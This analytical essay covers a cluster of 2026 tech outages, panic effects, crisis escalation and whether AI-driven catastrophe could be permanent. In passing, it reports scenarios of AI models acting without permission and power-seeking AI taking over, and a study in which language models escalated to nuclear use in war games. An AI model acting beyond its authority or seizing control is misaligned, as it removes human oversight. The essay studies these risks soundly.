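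Microsoft's defect was in a network fix, but the company rolled out that fix over several weeks in July and has not said what it was for. Microsoft also said that "AI / agents" did not cause the outage. The FAA's contractor was replacing old equipment, not closing a security hole, and if the technician hurried, nothing suggests that AI was the reason. Apple's update could have been a security fix. United, JPMorgan Chase and Marriott have said too little for outsiders to judge.

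Clayton made a much broader claim, attributing the outages in general to companies patching on a "much larger scale" than before. Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, cites a Washington Sun report that most of the failures resulted from attempts to repair flaws found by AI. These claims fit poorly with the published causes of the two largest failures, at Microsoft and the FAA, though officials and bank executives may know things that they have not published.

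The Trump administration also said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked. That is consistent with Clayton's explanation if "linked" means they shared an attacker or a fault. Thousands of organisations could each break their own systems while fixing the same flaw in PHP. Their outages would then have a common cause and tend to come in the same weeks, even though no fault spread between them.

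Safety work can cause an outage even when nobody is in a hurry. Workday, which runs personnel software for about 11,500 organisations, went down on 13 November during a test of its disaster-recovery site. Services at the backup site unexpectedly connected to the live databases, and Workday shut customers out while it checked the data.

### Could it have been a coincidence?

T.J. Marlin, who runs a company called Guardrail Technologies, told the Los Angeles Times that pure coincidence across so many critical systems was "statistically improbable". He thought the failures pointed to something shared, such as a supplier, an update or AI. Whether he is right depends on how often major outages happen anyway. If they are independent and occur λ times a week on average, the chance of exactly k in a given week is

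P(k) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!

The table uses this formula to find the chance of six or more.

| Average number of major outages a week | Chance of six or more in a given week | Such weeks expected in 13 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 0.45% | 3 |
| 2 | 1.7% | 11 |

A small change in the assumed base rate changes whether the November outages suggest a common cause. If outages average one a week, the chance of at least one week like the one in November over 13 years is about a third, so it would be surprising but hardly proof of a common cause. If they average 1.5 a week, we would expect several such weeks in that time.

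I have used 13 years because of a historical count by Rohit Krishnan, an AI researcher.

 

TechRadar reports his finding that this was probably the worst run of outages since August 2013. By chance, we would expect 0.4 such runs in 13 years at one outage a week, and 3 at 1.5 outages a week. One run falls between these, so his count fits coincidence reasonably well, but it is weak evidence because TechRadar does not explain what he counted as an outage.

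The table also understates how often clusters occur, because it uses fixed weeks. The November failures ran from a Thursday to a Tuesday, so weeks that start on Monday would split them into groups of two and five. People notice a cluster whatever day it starts. At one outage a week, there would be about 676 outages in 13 years. Each would have a 0.3 per cent chance of following exactly five others within seven days. That gives about two clusters of six instead of 0.4, or slightly fewer if we avoid counting the same cluster twice.

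The base rate also depends on which outages count as major. United's failure lasted half an hour and affected fewer than 150 flights, and Marriott's customers had trouble signing in. If these count, every similar failure has to count too, and the base rate would then be well above one a week. Reporters also look harder for outages after a big one, so they pick up small failures they would normally ignore.

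Downdetector, a site where people report that a service isn't working, at least defines a large outage consistently, as one where a single company draws more than 50,000 American reports in a day. Gioino (2026), in *‘The whole internet screams at once’*, reports that this happens a little more than once a week on average, and that it happened four times in the week of the failures. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, gives five major outages in 30 days as typical. At that rate, the formula predicts four or more in about one week out of 32.

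Real outages cluster more than the formula predicts. In the past year, Christmas week and a week in June each had more than four large outages, while the formula predicts such a week only about once every three years. So outages are probably not fully independent, but AI need not be the reason. At Christmas, for example, heavy demand could strain many companies' systems at once.

If hurried patching had doubled the rate of large outages for a whole month, we would expect about ten in 30 days. Walker reports three in the 30 days to 16 November, and a count that low would have about a 1 per cent chance at the doubled rate. Gioino adds that large outages have become less common since about 2022. These figures are evidence against a sustained rise, but they could miss a burst of patching that lasted a few days. Downdetector's data also don't show what caused an outage or whether the NSA's network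 is working. Coincidence is enough to explain the timing, though some of the failures could still share a cause. Herbert Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, considered a common agent behind all of them very unlikely but possible.

### Fear as a second source of harm

What people believe about an outage can also do harm. ITPro's *Analysts dispel ‘conspiracy theories’ surrounding recent tech outages* reports rumours that Russia, Iran or rogue AI agents were to blame. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, suggested that AI systems able to write and change code could be contributing. Mathis reports a spree of panic buying, and people in the United States and Britain bought generators and emergency supplies. *Tech outages*, an opinion piece by Basu (2026), notes that emergency alerts reached millions of phones during the outages. When a reporter asked California's governor, Gavin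 Newsom, whether people should stock up on food and toilet paper, he replied that "we should always be saving up for a rainy day".

Panic buying can create the shortage that people fear. Suppose a town's shops hold enough groceries for ten days of normal sales. If a quarter of households each buy an extra 40 days' worth, they will empty the shelves, even though every farm and lorry is working normally. Even a household that never believed the rumours then has a good reason to buy whatever it can find.

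A bank is even more vulnerable. If customers take a delayed payment as a sign that their bank is failing, they may withdraw their money, and a software bug could cause a run even after engineers have fixed it. The Associated Press describes jitters in the financial system after the JPMorgan Chase failure, but not a run. It is also unclear how much people bought in the panic, so the November outages show that public fear can make a failure worse, but not how much worse.

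Official reassurance was less effective than it might have been. Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue, asked how organisations could rule out a cyberattack without knowing the cause. An organisation can sometimes rule out an intruder before it finds the bug, but outsiders cannot easily check this. Four days after the ground stop, Duffy said the root cause was still unclear. Hackers had also breached an unclassified system at the CIA, and although that breach was separate from the outages, it made talk of an attack sound more plausible.

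### How much of the sequence occurred

*Fast capability gains* were present in a narrow form. AI's ability to find flaws improved faster than many organisations could adjust their procedures for repairing them.

*Wide deployment despite known faults* was mostly absent. The systems that failed were ordinary software and network equipment, not AI agents, and Microsoft did not know about its defect. The closest parallel is the technician in Arkansas, who carried on even though the router was clearly having problems.

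The outages involved *costly dependence*, but on older technology. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) reports that Canadian hospitals, transit agencies and governments lost their email. Many organisations had fallbacks. British police told people with urgent concerns to telephone, and Teams meetings worked for most of the outage. The FAA had no fallback that could support normal traffic, so it stopped departures.

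*A shock that spreads* occurred in both Microsoft's and the FAA's networks, much as Perrow's theory would predict. Microsoft's safeguard moved Teams traffic onto a vulnerable gateway, and the FAA's backup line carried the flood. But faults passed between organisations only to a limited extent, such as when tools that connect OpenAI's and Anthropic's products to Microsoft 365 returned errors.

The response did not fail, despite the confusing explanations. The FAA disconnected the troublesome routers in Arkansas and Texas, and aircraft already in the air landed safely. Microsoft's usual tools could not quickly undo a change from July, and restarted servers froze again under the backlog, so its engineers wrote a fix, installed it on groups of servers and let traffic return gradually.

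The services themselves show no sign so far of lasting damage. El Cronista reports that Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages. Mail servers normally retry messages that fail to get through, and Microsoft extended the retry period from 24 to 48 hours. Most emails and flights can wait, though some delays cause a permanent loss, such as when a passenger misses a funeral.

None of the seven outages was a chaotic failure, because each organisation kept control of its own repairs. The organisations also had some luck with the timing, as Microsoft's outage ended at 11:10 am Eastern time on 13 November, a little over four hours before the air traffic network became unstable. Airlines that used Outlook therefore had their email back by the time they had to rebook passengers.

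## Why governments and rivals might fail to contain a crisis

In the November outages, each organisation could repair its own systems without anyone's permission. A crisis that crosses borders is harder to contain, because a government may have only hours to decide whether it faces a fault or an attack, while a rival watches what it does. In the fifth stage of the sequence, the response is assumed to fail.

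### Too late, mistaken or provocative

A response can fail in three ways, and the frozen payments at several hundred banks could lead to any of them. If ministers approve emergency cash the next morning, they act *too late* for firms that had to pay wages on the day of the freeze. If they mistake the faulty update for a cyberattack and order the banks to disconnect from the model's supplier, they act *on wrong information*, and the supplier can no longer send the repair. Or they may respond promptly and know it is a fault, but *provoke* a rival by putting their military hackers on alert in case it exploits the confusion. The rival sees preparations for an attack and does the same, which creates a new danger.

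Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. Suppose the freeze costs $10 million an hour, and officials have a 60 per cent chance of diagnosing it correctly after one hour and a 90 per cent chance after six. Waiting the extra five hours would cost $50 million and cut the chance of a mistake by 30 percentage points. The wait is worthwhile only if a mistaken response would cost more than about $167 million. Accusing a nuclear power of an attack it did not commit could easily cost more than that. Lending cash to banks that turn out not to need it would probably cost much less, so officials should lend before they are sure of the cause but wait for a firmer diagnosis before accusing anyone.

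Governments can move quickly when a threat is obvious. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak contrasts their fast reaction to COVID-19 with their slow reaction to climate change. He suspects AI risk may look more like climate change, "diffuse, politically contested, and gradual until it is not". A chaotic failure could resemble both. A payments freeze would get ministers' attention at once, but the earlier, gradual dismissal of clerks that made the freeze so damaging would not. He also observes that legislatures and courts have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive branch, so the first response would probably come from a few officials, with little outside scrutiny of whether they had understood the problem.

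### From lost jobs to a first strike

Barak sketches one way such failures could lead to war. In this scenario, many people lose their jobs and blame AI, fairly or not. The backlash slows data centre construction, computing power becomes scarce, and companies reserve it for their best-paying customers, which increases inequality. A terrorist group then uses AI in an attack that does significant but not catastrophic damage. The American government panics and stops companies from releasing new models to the public, partly because it wants the computing power for itself.

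From then on, only the laboratories and the national security agencies use the best models. Rumours spread about what these models can do, and gain some support when one or two of the models act in the outside world without permission. China stops releasing its models openly and begins a secret programme. Each country fears the other, as in the race to build the hydrogen bomb. Eventually one country believes that AI and robotics have given it a large but temporary advantage, and it is tempted to strike first.

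The early steps are fairly easy to believe. Employment figures show no widespread displacement so far, but the example requires only that people blame AI for the job losses they see. The limited attack is also plausible. Barak expects AI to eventually help cybersecurity defenders more than attackers, but attackers may adopt it sooner. The shortage of computing power fits the example less well. It would also slow the development of better models, so the initial backlash would delay the final race.

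A ban on all new public models, which the government in Barak's example imposes in a panic, would be drastic. The nearest precedent is the American export-control directive that cut European customers off from two models in June. A general ban would hurt companies that have borrowed heavily to build data centres. President Trump has said the United States opposes anything "to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI.) But a policy announced in calmer times is weak evidence of what officials would do after an attack.

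Secrecy would turn an American mistake into an international problem. Barak points out that failures are easier to miss in a closed setting than when millions of people use a model. Foreign officials would also have less information. They can test a model that is on public sale, but they have to guess what a secret one can do, and they may overestimate it, as American officials overestimated the number of Soviet bombers and missiles in the 1950s.

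The last step is the weakest. Barak's comparison counts against it, because the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years after 1945 and a large lead for years afterwards. Some American officials argued for a preventive war, but no president started one. To start one today, a country would have to believe that it could disable nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons, including those on submarines, before any were fired. Better programming agents or factory robots would not make that possible.

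The step would become more plausible if AI made submarines easy to find or missiles easy to shoot down. The country that was behind might then be tempted too. A nuclear power that expects its rival's defences to make its weapons useless has a reason to use them before that happens, which Barak lists as a separate danger.

### How a temporary lead changes the incentives

Even a leader who does not want war can be tempted to strike. The numbers in the table below show how good each outcome is for the country that is ahead, from 0 for its destruction to 100 for a secure peace. They are invented and exclude the deaths the strike would cause in the other country.

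| | Rival would never attack | Rival would attack later |
|---|---|---|
| Strike now, while ahead | 70 | 70 |
| Wait until the lead is gone | 100 | 10 |

If q is the probability that the rival would attack later, waiting is worth 100 − 90q on average. Striking looks better once q is above one third. Without a lead, a strike might be worth only 30, and q would have to be above 78 per cent for striking to look better. The temporary lead means that a moderate fear of attack is enough to favour striking, even if both countries would prefer peace.

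The rival can make the same calculation. If it expects a strike, it has a reason to attack first, which makes the leading country's fear more justified. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. It is a feedback loop like those in debt and wages, except that each round adds suspicion instead of losses.

The loop stops if the rival can reliably retaliate. Suppose its submarines would survive a strike and destroy the leading country's cities. Striking might then be worth 5 to the leading country, which is less than the worst result of waiting, so it should wait no matter how much it distrusts its rival.

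Doubt about the lead also discourages a strike. Suppose the leading country thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its new weapons won't work, and a failed strike is worth nothing. A strike is then worth 49 on average, and q has to be above 57 per cent, instead of 33, for striking to be the better choice. Secrecy therefore has mixed effects, because it makes a rival's intentions look worse but also makes the leading country less sure of what it would face.

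### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

Governments may ask AI for advice in such a crisis, so it matters how language models reason under this kind of pressure. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union. The models played 21 games, 12 of them with a deadline, for a total of 329 turns.

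In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and announced an intended action. Each then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced, without seeing the other's choice. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, a model threatened an all-out nuclear strike. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, however small. When one side made a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight with a deadline, because the deadline made it far more willing to escalate.

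In the game, a nuclear-level action also had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming more aggressive than the player had chosen, and only that player knew this was unintended. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of the games, which is about what we should expect when a small risk recurs. If each action has a 10 per cent chance of an accident, 20 actions have an 88 per cent chance of at least one. Models reached full nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases were accidents after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action.

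The rules explain some of this aggression. Whichever side escalated further gained territory, and a side that gained enough won outright, so conceding had an obvious downside and little reward. Payne also found that in every game about a shift in power, the models reasoned that they should act before an opportunity closed. But in the scenario, the rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again, so this shows that the models could follow the logic of a temporary advantage, not that they would have reasoned this way without being told. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that the games with deadlines also had different storylines.

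A larger test that did not reward escalation found less of it. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios written by experts in international relations, and varied which country was making the decision. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers, depending on the model. They rarely recommended actually using them. The highest rate was 1.9 per cent, for a more advanced version of Gemini than the one Payne used.

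A low rate of nuclear use per decision can still add up over a long crisis. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If nuclear use had an independent 1.9 per cent chance of occurring at each decision, about 45 per cent of games would include it. For 95 per cent of games to include it, the chance per decision would have to be about 9 per cent. So repetition could account for part of the gap between the two studies. The rest probably comes from Payne's rules, the way the two sides provoked each other and differences between the models.

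Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so bad advice from an AI is a more realistic danger than an AI giving the order. That advice may also vary by chance. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. An official who asked once would not know whether asking again would produce the opposite recommendation.

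### Whether people would just let it happen

Barak's example has a backlash but no successful correction. Nobody lifts the restrictions after the panic, no election changes the policy, and the two governments never negotiate. Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes this objection more generally in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that scenarios of gradual AI catastrophe contain only feedback that makes the risks worse.

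The paper criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a 2025 scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, but does not discuss Barak. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and lost rights slowly combine until society collapses. Jedlička thinks both treat people as onlookers, when in reality people notice what is happening to them, argue about who is to blame and organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and in 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly to win limits on AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile workers were. Countries also differ in how well they protect workers, so the same collapse is less likely to happen everywhere.

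Correction can greatly weaken a feedback loop. Suppose each dollar of lost income leads to another 50 cents of losses. If protests persuade the government to replace 30 of those 50 cents, the total loss falls from 2 to 1.25 times the initial loss. A scenario that leaves out such corrections will exaggerate the damage.

Governments can also overcorrect. Suppose a country uses AI 10 points more than it can safely manage, on a 100-point scale. If the government removes half of the excess each year, the gap shrinks to 5 points and then to 2.5. If it panics and cuts use by 25 points, the country ends up 15 points below the safe level and loses many of the benefits. If it then overcorrects by the same proportion, the country ends up 22.5 points above. Barak worries about such swings. In the worst version he describes, the country has too much and too little use at once, because the public rejects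 self-driving cars and medical AI while the armed forces rush to deploy autonomous weapons.

Jedlička calls a very strong reaction a *social singularity*. A technological singularity is the point at which AI starts to improve so fast that it transforms society. A social singularity is a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect the technological one. The reaction has to be powerful enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so protest or slow regulation alone would not qualify. A social singularity could come first and prevent the technological singularity that people feared.

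Some politicians already want this kind of redirection. VOA reports that in November 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. A law that did this might count as a social singularity, though her post alone does not. The exact threshold is hard to identify, which makes the idea difficult to test.

Jedlička gives good reasons to expect resistance, but weaker ones to expect it to work. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived direct effect, and that a suppressed revolt can strengthen those in power. Jedlička also imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their work to it. If that conflict became violent during a payments crisis, the government would face two emergencies at once. The objection is therefore a much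 stronger argument against a smooth slide into disaster than against a chaotic failure, in which people resist but still can't control the outcome.

### Laws and hotlines in 2026

Some governments acquired new tools in 2026, but most of them suit slow problems better than sudden ones. In August the European Commission gained the power to enforce the European Union's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can demand information from a developer, evaluate its model, fine it and require it to withdraw the model from the European market. These powers are strong against a known fault, but they were only four months old by December. They also rely on formal requests and replies, which suit a dispute that lasts months better than a crisis that lasts hours.

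California's law on the most advanced models, in force since January, addresses the problem of wrong information. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such a deadline would have done little to shorten the delay in the Hugging Face breach, because most of that delay came before OpenAI noticed.

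The White House accord with AI companies is voluntary. It may encourage good habits, but officials cannot use it to force a company to share information in an emergency.

The agreements between the United States and China are the most relevant to Barak's example. In late September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue about AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Both official texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), promised another exchange by the end of November and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech that the dialogue had begun and that he expected the countries to exchange methods of testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state agency Sputnik.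 But he said they were still setting up the incident channel, more than six weeks after agreeing on it.

A working channel would help only if the other side believed what it heard. Suppose an American AI agent damages a Chinese power grid, and Chinese officials think an accident and an attack are equally likely. The Americans would certainly call after an accident, but they would also call after half of all attacks to pass them off as accidents. A call therefore raises the probability of an accident only from 50 to 67 per cent. If the Americans also send computer records, and could back a false call with convincing fakes after only one attack in ten, the probability rises to 91 per cent. But such records might reveal how a secret model works, so the side that most needs to send them may be reluctant.

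Governments also need their rivals to answer when they call. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said China had declined a call between the two countries' defence chiefs.

When Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they also agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. In the Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi spoke more generally of preventing security risks and keeping AI "under human control". The two governments may therefore understand the agreement differently.

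Even a clear promise would not prevent the last step in Barak's example, because people decide to strike. It would help against an automated system that misreads a signal, provided the person involved can question its reading. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a computer's warning of five American missiles was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. An officer with a few seconds and no other evidence might approve what the system recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on machines in this way under wartime pressure unless governments define which decisions people must make. He added that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war.

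The race continued during the talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent says the military understanding has nothing to do with this competition, the Straits Times reports. But the limits could change the incentives in the payoff table. If they prolong the American lead, the United States has less reason to act before losing it, while China has more reason to fear waiting.

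## Whether the damage would last

The sixth stage depends on people being unable to repair the damage from the first five. It is the stage most open to doubt, because people have usually recovered from past disasters. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people between 1347 and 1352, and the survivors rebuilt their towns and trade. American output fell by more than a quarter after 1929 but passed its old level within eight years. By the early 1950s, West German factories were producing more than before the war.

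The worst exception to recovery is the Americas after 1492. Disease and conquest killed most of the population, and the Aztec and Inca states never returned. The damage lasted partly because newcomers took power during the disaster and kept it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) conclude in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that past disasters don't prove either way whether people will recover from the next one.

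### Three degrees of damage

In a *severe crisis*, people still have the means to repair the damage. For example, payments might freeze for three weeks and thousands of firms might close, but new firms would replace them within a few years. In a *long loss of capacity*, people lack the means of repair for decades. Banks might want to return to manual checks, but the last clerks would have retired long ago, and anyone who could train new ones would be busy keeping the power stations running. An *existential catastrophe* permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. The philosopher Toby Ord, who proposed this definition, gives extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship as examples.

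Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, counts several million deaths as a catastrophe, but only some catastrophes are existential, and the number of deaths doesn't determine which. A plague that killed half of humanity might leave survivors who could rebuild, while a permanent world dictatorship could be existential even if it took power without killing anyone.

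This distinction matters for the invented probabilities of the six stages. If each of the first five has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance that all five happen is 33 per cent. If they all happen, some lasting damage is almost certain, since some firms will never reopen. But if only one such crisis in fifty destroys humanity's potential, the chance that the sequence ends that way is about 0.7 per cent.

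### Bales's polycrisis argument

A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) argues that AI could cause a polycrisis that ends in existential catastrophe.

Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, assumes that AI will become much more capable and spread throughout the economy. His other assumptions rule out the best-known disaster stories, at least at the start. Many governments and companies share power, so none can ignore the others if they unite against it. Change is fast, but people can still keep up with it, even if they need AI tools to do so. No AI agent has insatiable goals, like the imaginary machine that conquers the world to make more paperclips.

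The first of Bales's three claims, HARMS, is that AI will do harm in several ways. Criminals could use it for cyberattacks, governments for surveillance, propagandists for disinformation and terrorists for biological weapons. Wages could fall, and wealth and power could become concentrated in a few hands. Accidents could do more harm than before even if AI makes fewer mistakes than people, because one failure can bring down a whole connected system. This is the easiest of the three claims to accept because Bales needs only some of these harms to occur.

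The second claim, INTERACTION, is that the harms together will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. Suppose a cyberattack on hospitals and a failure of the power grid would each cost $1 billion. If the same engineers have to repair both, one repair starts a week late, and the total might be $3 billion. Bales argues more generally that AI could weaken a society's ability to deal with any problem at all:

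- Inequality creates ambitious people who cannot join the elite and try to overthrow it, with support from a resentful public.
- Each emergency uses up staff and money. At the worst points of the COVID-19 pandemic, British hospitals had little capacity left for anything else.
- The rich can protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so the people with the most power have less reason to act.
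- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what has gone wrong.

One harm can also reduce others. Bales concedes that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face breach are a small example. He sets such cases aside, along with most of AI's benefits, because he wants to examine how things could go badly wrong. This is a reasonable way to find a path to disaster, but not to estimate how likely that path is.

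The third claim, CATASTROPHE, is that the combined harm will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. Bales describes three main ways this could happen. A few people or states could gain power that they never lose, people could hand so many decisions to AI that nobody steers society any more, or power-seeking AI could take over a society too disordered to resist. Here he drops his starting assumptions, which describe only how the polycrisis begins.

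The second and third claims are in some tension. INTERACTION involves governments too weak to cope, while a lasting dictatorship needs an exceptionally strong one. Bales replies in a footnote that AI might weaken some states and strengthen others, or first weaken a state, allowing a coup that then strengthens it. That is possible, but in fewer cases, because the disorder has to ruin the institutions that would resist a dictator and spare those the dictator needs.

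Bales claims only that the argument is plausible enough to deserve further study, and compares it to NASA's work on how a space mission could fail. The argument is plausible enough for that. But, as with the six stages, a conclusion that depends on several plausible claims can still be unlikely, and Bales gives no probabilities for his claims.

### How a survivable shock becomes unsurvivable

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, the cause is one abrupt event, such as a superintelligence seizing control. Under Kasirzadeh's *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The trigger can be a modest event that society could have survived before the disruptions weakened it.

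In her scenario for 2040, the trigger is a cyberattack on power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down financial markets that AI has already made unstable. Riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of news, governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The attack is a poor example of a modest trigger, because blackouts across three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society.

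The claim that resilience can wear away is easier to support. *Expert Assessment* (2025), which covers AI's environmental risks, notes that resilience often depends on diversity and spare capacity, which tend to conflict with short-term efficiency. A farm that plants only the crop its software recommends may earn more in most years but lose everything in a bad one. The bank that dismissed its clerks also gave up spare capacity for short-term efficiency.

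Kasirzadeh leaves dynamic models of these processes to future work, but a very simple one can illustrate the main idea. A society's capacity to run essential services starts at 100, and each shock removes 20 points. Before the next shock, the society regains a share r of its missing capacity. Essential services break down if capacity falls below 40.

| Shock | Capacity just after it, if r is 80% | If r is 30% |
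|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 76 | 66 |
| 3 | 75 | 56 |
| 4 | 75 | 49 |
| 5 | 75 | 45 |
| 6 | 75 | 41 |
| 7 | 75 | 39 |

With r at 80 per cent, the society recovers to about 95 before every shock and can continue indefinitely. With r at 30 per cent, the seventh shock causes a breakdown, even though it is no larger than the first.

If the shocks continue, capacity just after each one approaches

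100 − 20/r

with r written as a fraction. It stays above 40 only if r is more than a third, so a society that regains 35 per cent of its losses survives and one that regains 30 per cent does not. The time between shocks matters for the same reason. Suppose a country can repair half the damage in a year. If shocks come once a year, its capacity never falls below 60. If they come every six months, it can repair only 29 per cent before the next one, and it eventually breaks down.

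The decline depends on people learning nothing from the shocks. If they learn enough from each shock to make the next one 10 per cent smaller, capacity in the 30 per cent case never falls below about 58 and begins to improve after the fifth shock. This illustrates Jedlička's objection to Kasirzadeh's scenario, since the result changes once people respond to the shocks.

A breakdown in this model also does not have to last. If the shocks stop after the seventh and the society keeps regaining 30 per cent of what it is missing each round, it climbs from 39 to 79 in three more rounds. The damage becomes permanent only if the shocks never stop or the breakdown destroys the ability to recover.

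*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) uses a more detailed simulation, which has the same limit. It follows ten imagined civilisations for 1,000 years. In the "Wild West" future, a collapse destroys 70 per cent of technological capacity and 70 dormant years follow. The society then restarts with a tenth of its original resources, which last about 47 years before it collapses again. Across the ten futures, civilisations are active for between 38 and 100 per cent of the time. The results depend most on how fast a civilisation uses up resources and what share it regains after a collapse. But Blanco and colleagues chose these values without historical data, and in their model every collapse ends in recovery after a delay, so it can't be used to judge whether a real collapse could be permanent.

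Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted the whole world. When the Norse settlements in Greenland died out in the fifteenth century, people in China were unaffected, but a collapse today would be much harder to confine. However, COVID-19 is better evidence that shocks spread than that they last, because world output passed its 2019 level in 2021. Countries can also use their connections to send each other help.

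### What a claim of permanence has to show

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts a permanent catastrophe must first say which of three endpoints they mean. In the first, no humans are alive. In the second, people survive but have permanently lost the capacity for a viable civilisation. In the third, people may be numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost any real influence over civilisation's direction.

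The collapse of the world economy would not imply human extinction, because people live in many different places, some depend little on modern infrastructure, and survivors adapt. Someone who predicts extinction also has to explain what would kill the people who survive the collapse.

A prediction that the damage would be permanent must also account for what would survive, including knowledge, tools, institutions and the ability to organise. A society can recover without restoring the same banks or governments, as long as it has enough capacity for a viable future. Failure to recover by a certain date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. In 1400, Europe's population was still far below its level before the Black Death, but it later recovered.

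Sienicki and Sienicki divide the total risk into two parts:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Here E is any of the three endpoints, C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and Q is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints if C happens. If C has a 10 per cent chance and Q is 95 per cent, the first part is 0.5 per cent. The second part covers permanent losses, such as gradual disempowerment, that happen without an acute catastrophe.

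Q is easy to misread. If the chance of avoiding each endpoint is 95 per cent, the chance of avoiding all three could be anywhere from 85 to 95 per cent, depending on how much the endpoints overlap. Q can also fall when the world becomes safer. Suppose that 10 out of 100 possible futures contain a catastrophe, and two of those catastrophes are permanent. Q, the share of catastrophes that are recoverable, is then 80 per cent. If a safety measure prevents six of the recoverable catastrophes and one of the permanent ones, three remain, including one permanent one. Q drops to 67 per cent even though the risk of a permanent catastrophe has halved.

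These requirements help identify weak arguments for permanence, but they don't show that the damage would be temporary. Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate any of the quantities. Their standard is also hard to meet, since nobody can prove today that people in 2200 will find no way to recover. A forecaster who names a mechanism that would block recovery can still reasonably give permanence some probability.

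### What could block recovery

*Nuclear or biological war* could destroy much of what people would need to rebuild. Bales notes that a weakened society would be more vulnerable to war and pandemics, and that AI might help develop weapons that are deadlier than nuclear ones or easier to make. Disorder could make war more likely through the panic and rivalry that Barak describes, but the war would have to be far more destructive than any before it to do that much damage. In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that soot from a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could ruin harvests and kill more than five billion people. Even such a war would probably leave more than a billion people alive.

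Extinction would require something that killed the survivors, including those on remote islands. Permanent collapse would require something that kept their descendants from rebuilding over many centuries, despite inheriting books, metals and farmland. A biological weapon would have to reach isolated communities despite quarantine and kill nearly everyone there. More capable AI might make such a weapon easier to develop, but a breakdown of payments or public order would not by itself do so.

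*Entrenched rule by a few* could begin with the emergency powers that the government in the bank example never gives back. Bales expects AI could let autocrats watch everyone and replace soldiers who might refuse orders. To be permanent, their rule would have to survive the death of its founder, attempted coups, economic failure and foreign rivals. A regime with a 2 per cent chance of falling each year has a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century. Lowering the yearly chance to 0.1 per cent raises that figure to 90 per cent, but the chance of lasting a thousand years is still only 37 per cent. The regime would also have to control most of the world, or have rivals just as oppressive, because otherwise people elsewhere would still have a future worth hoping for.

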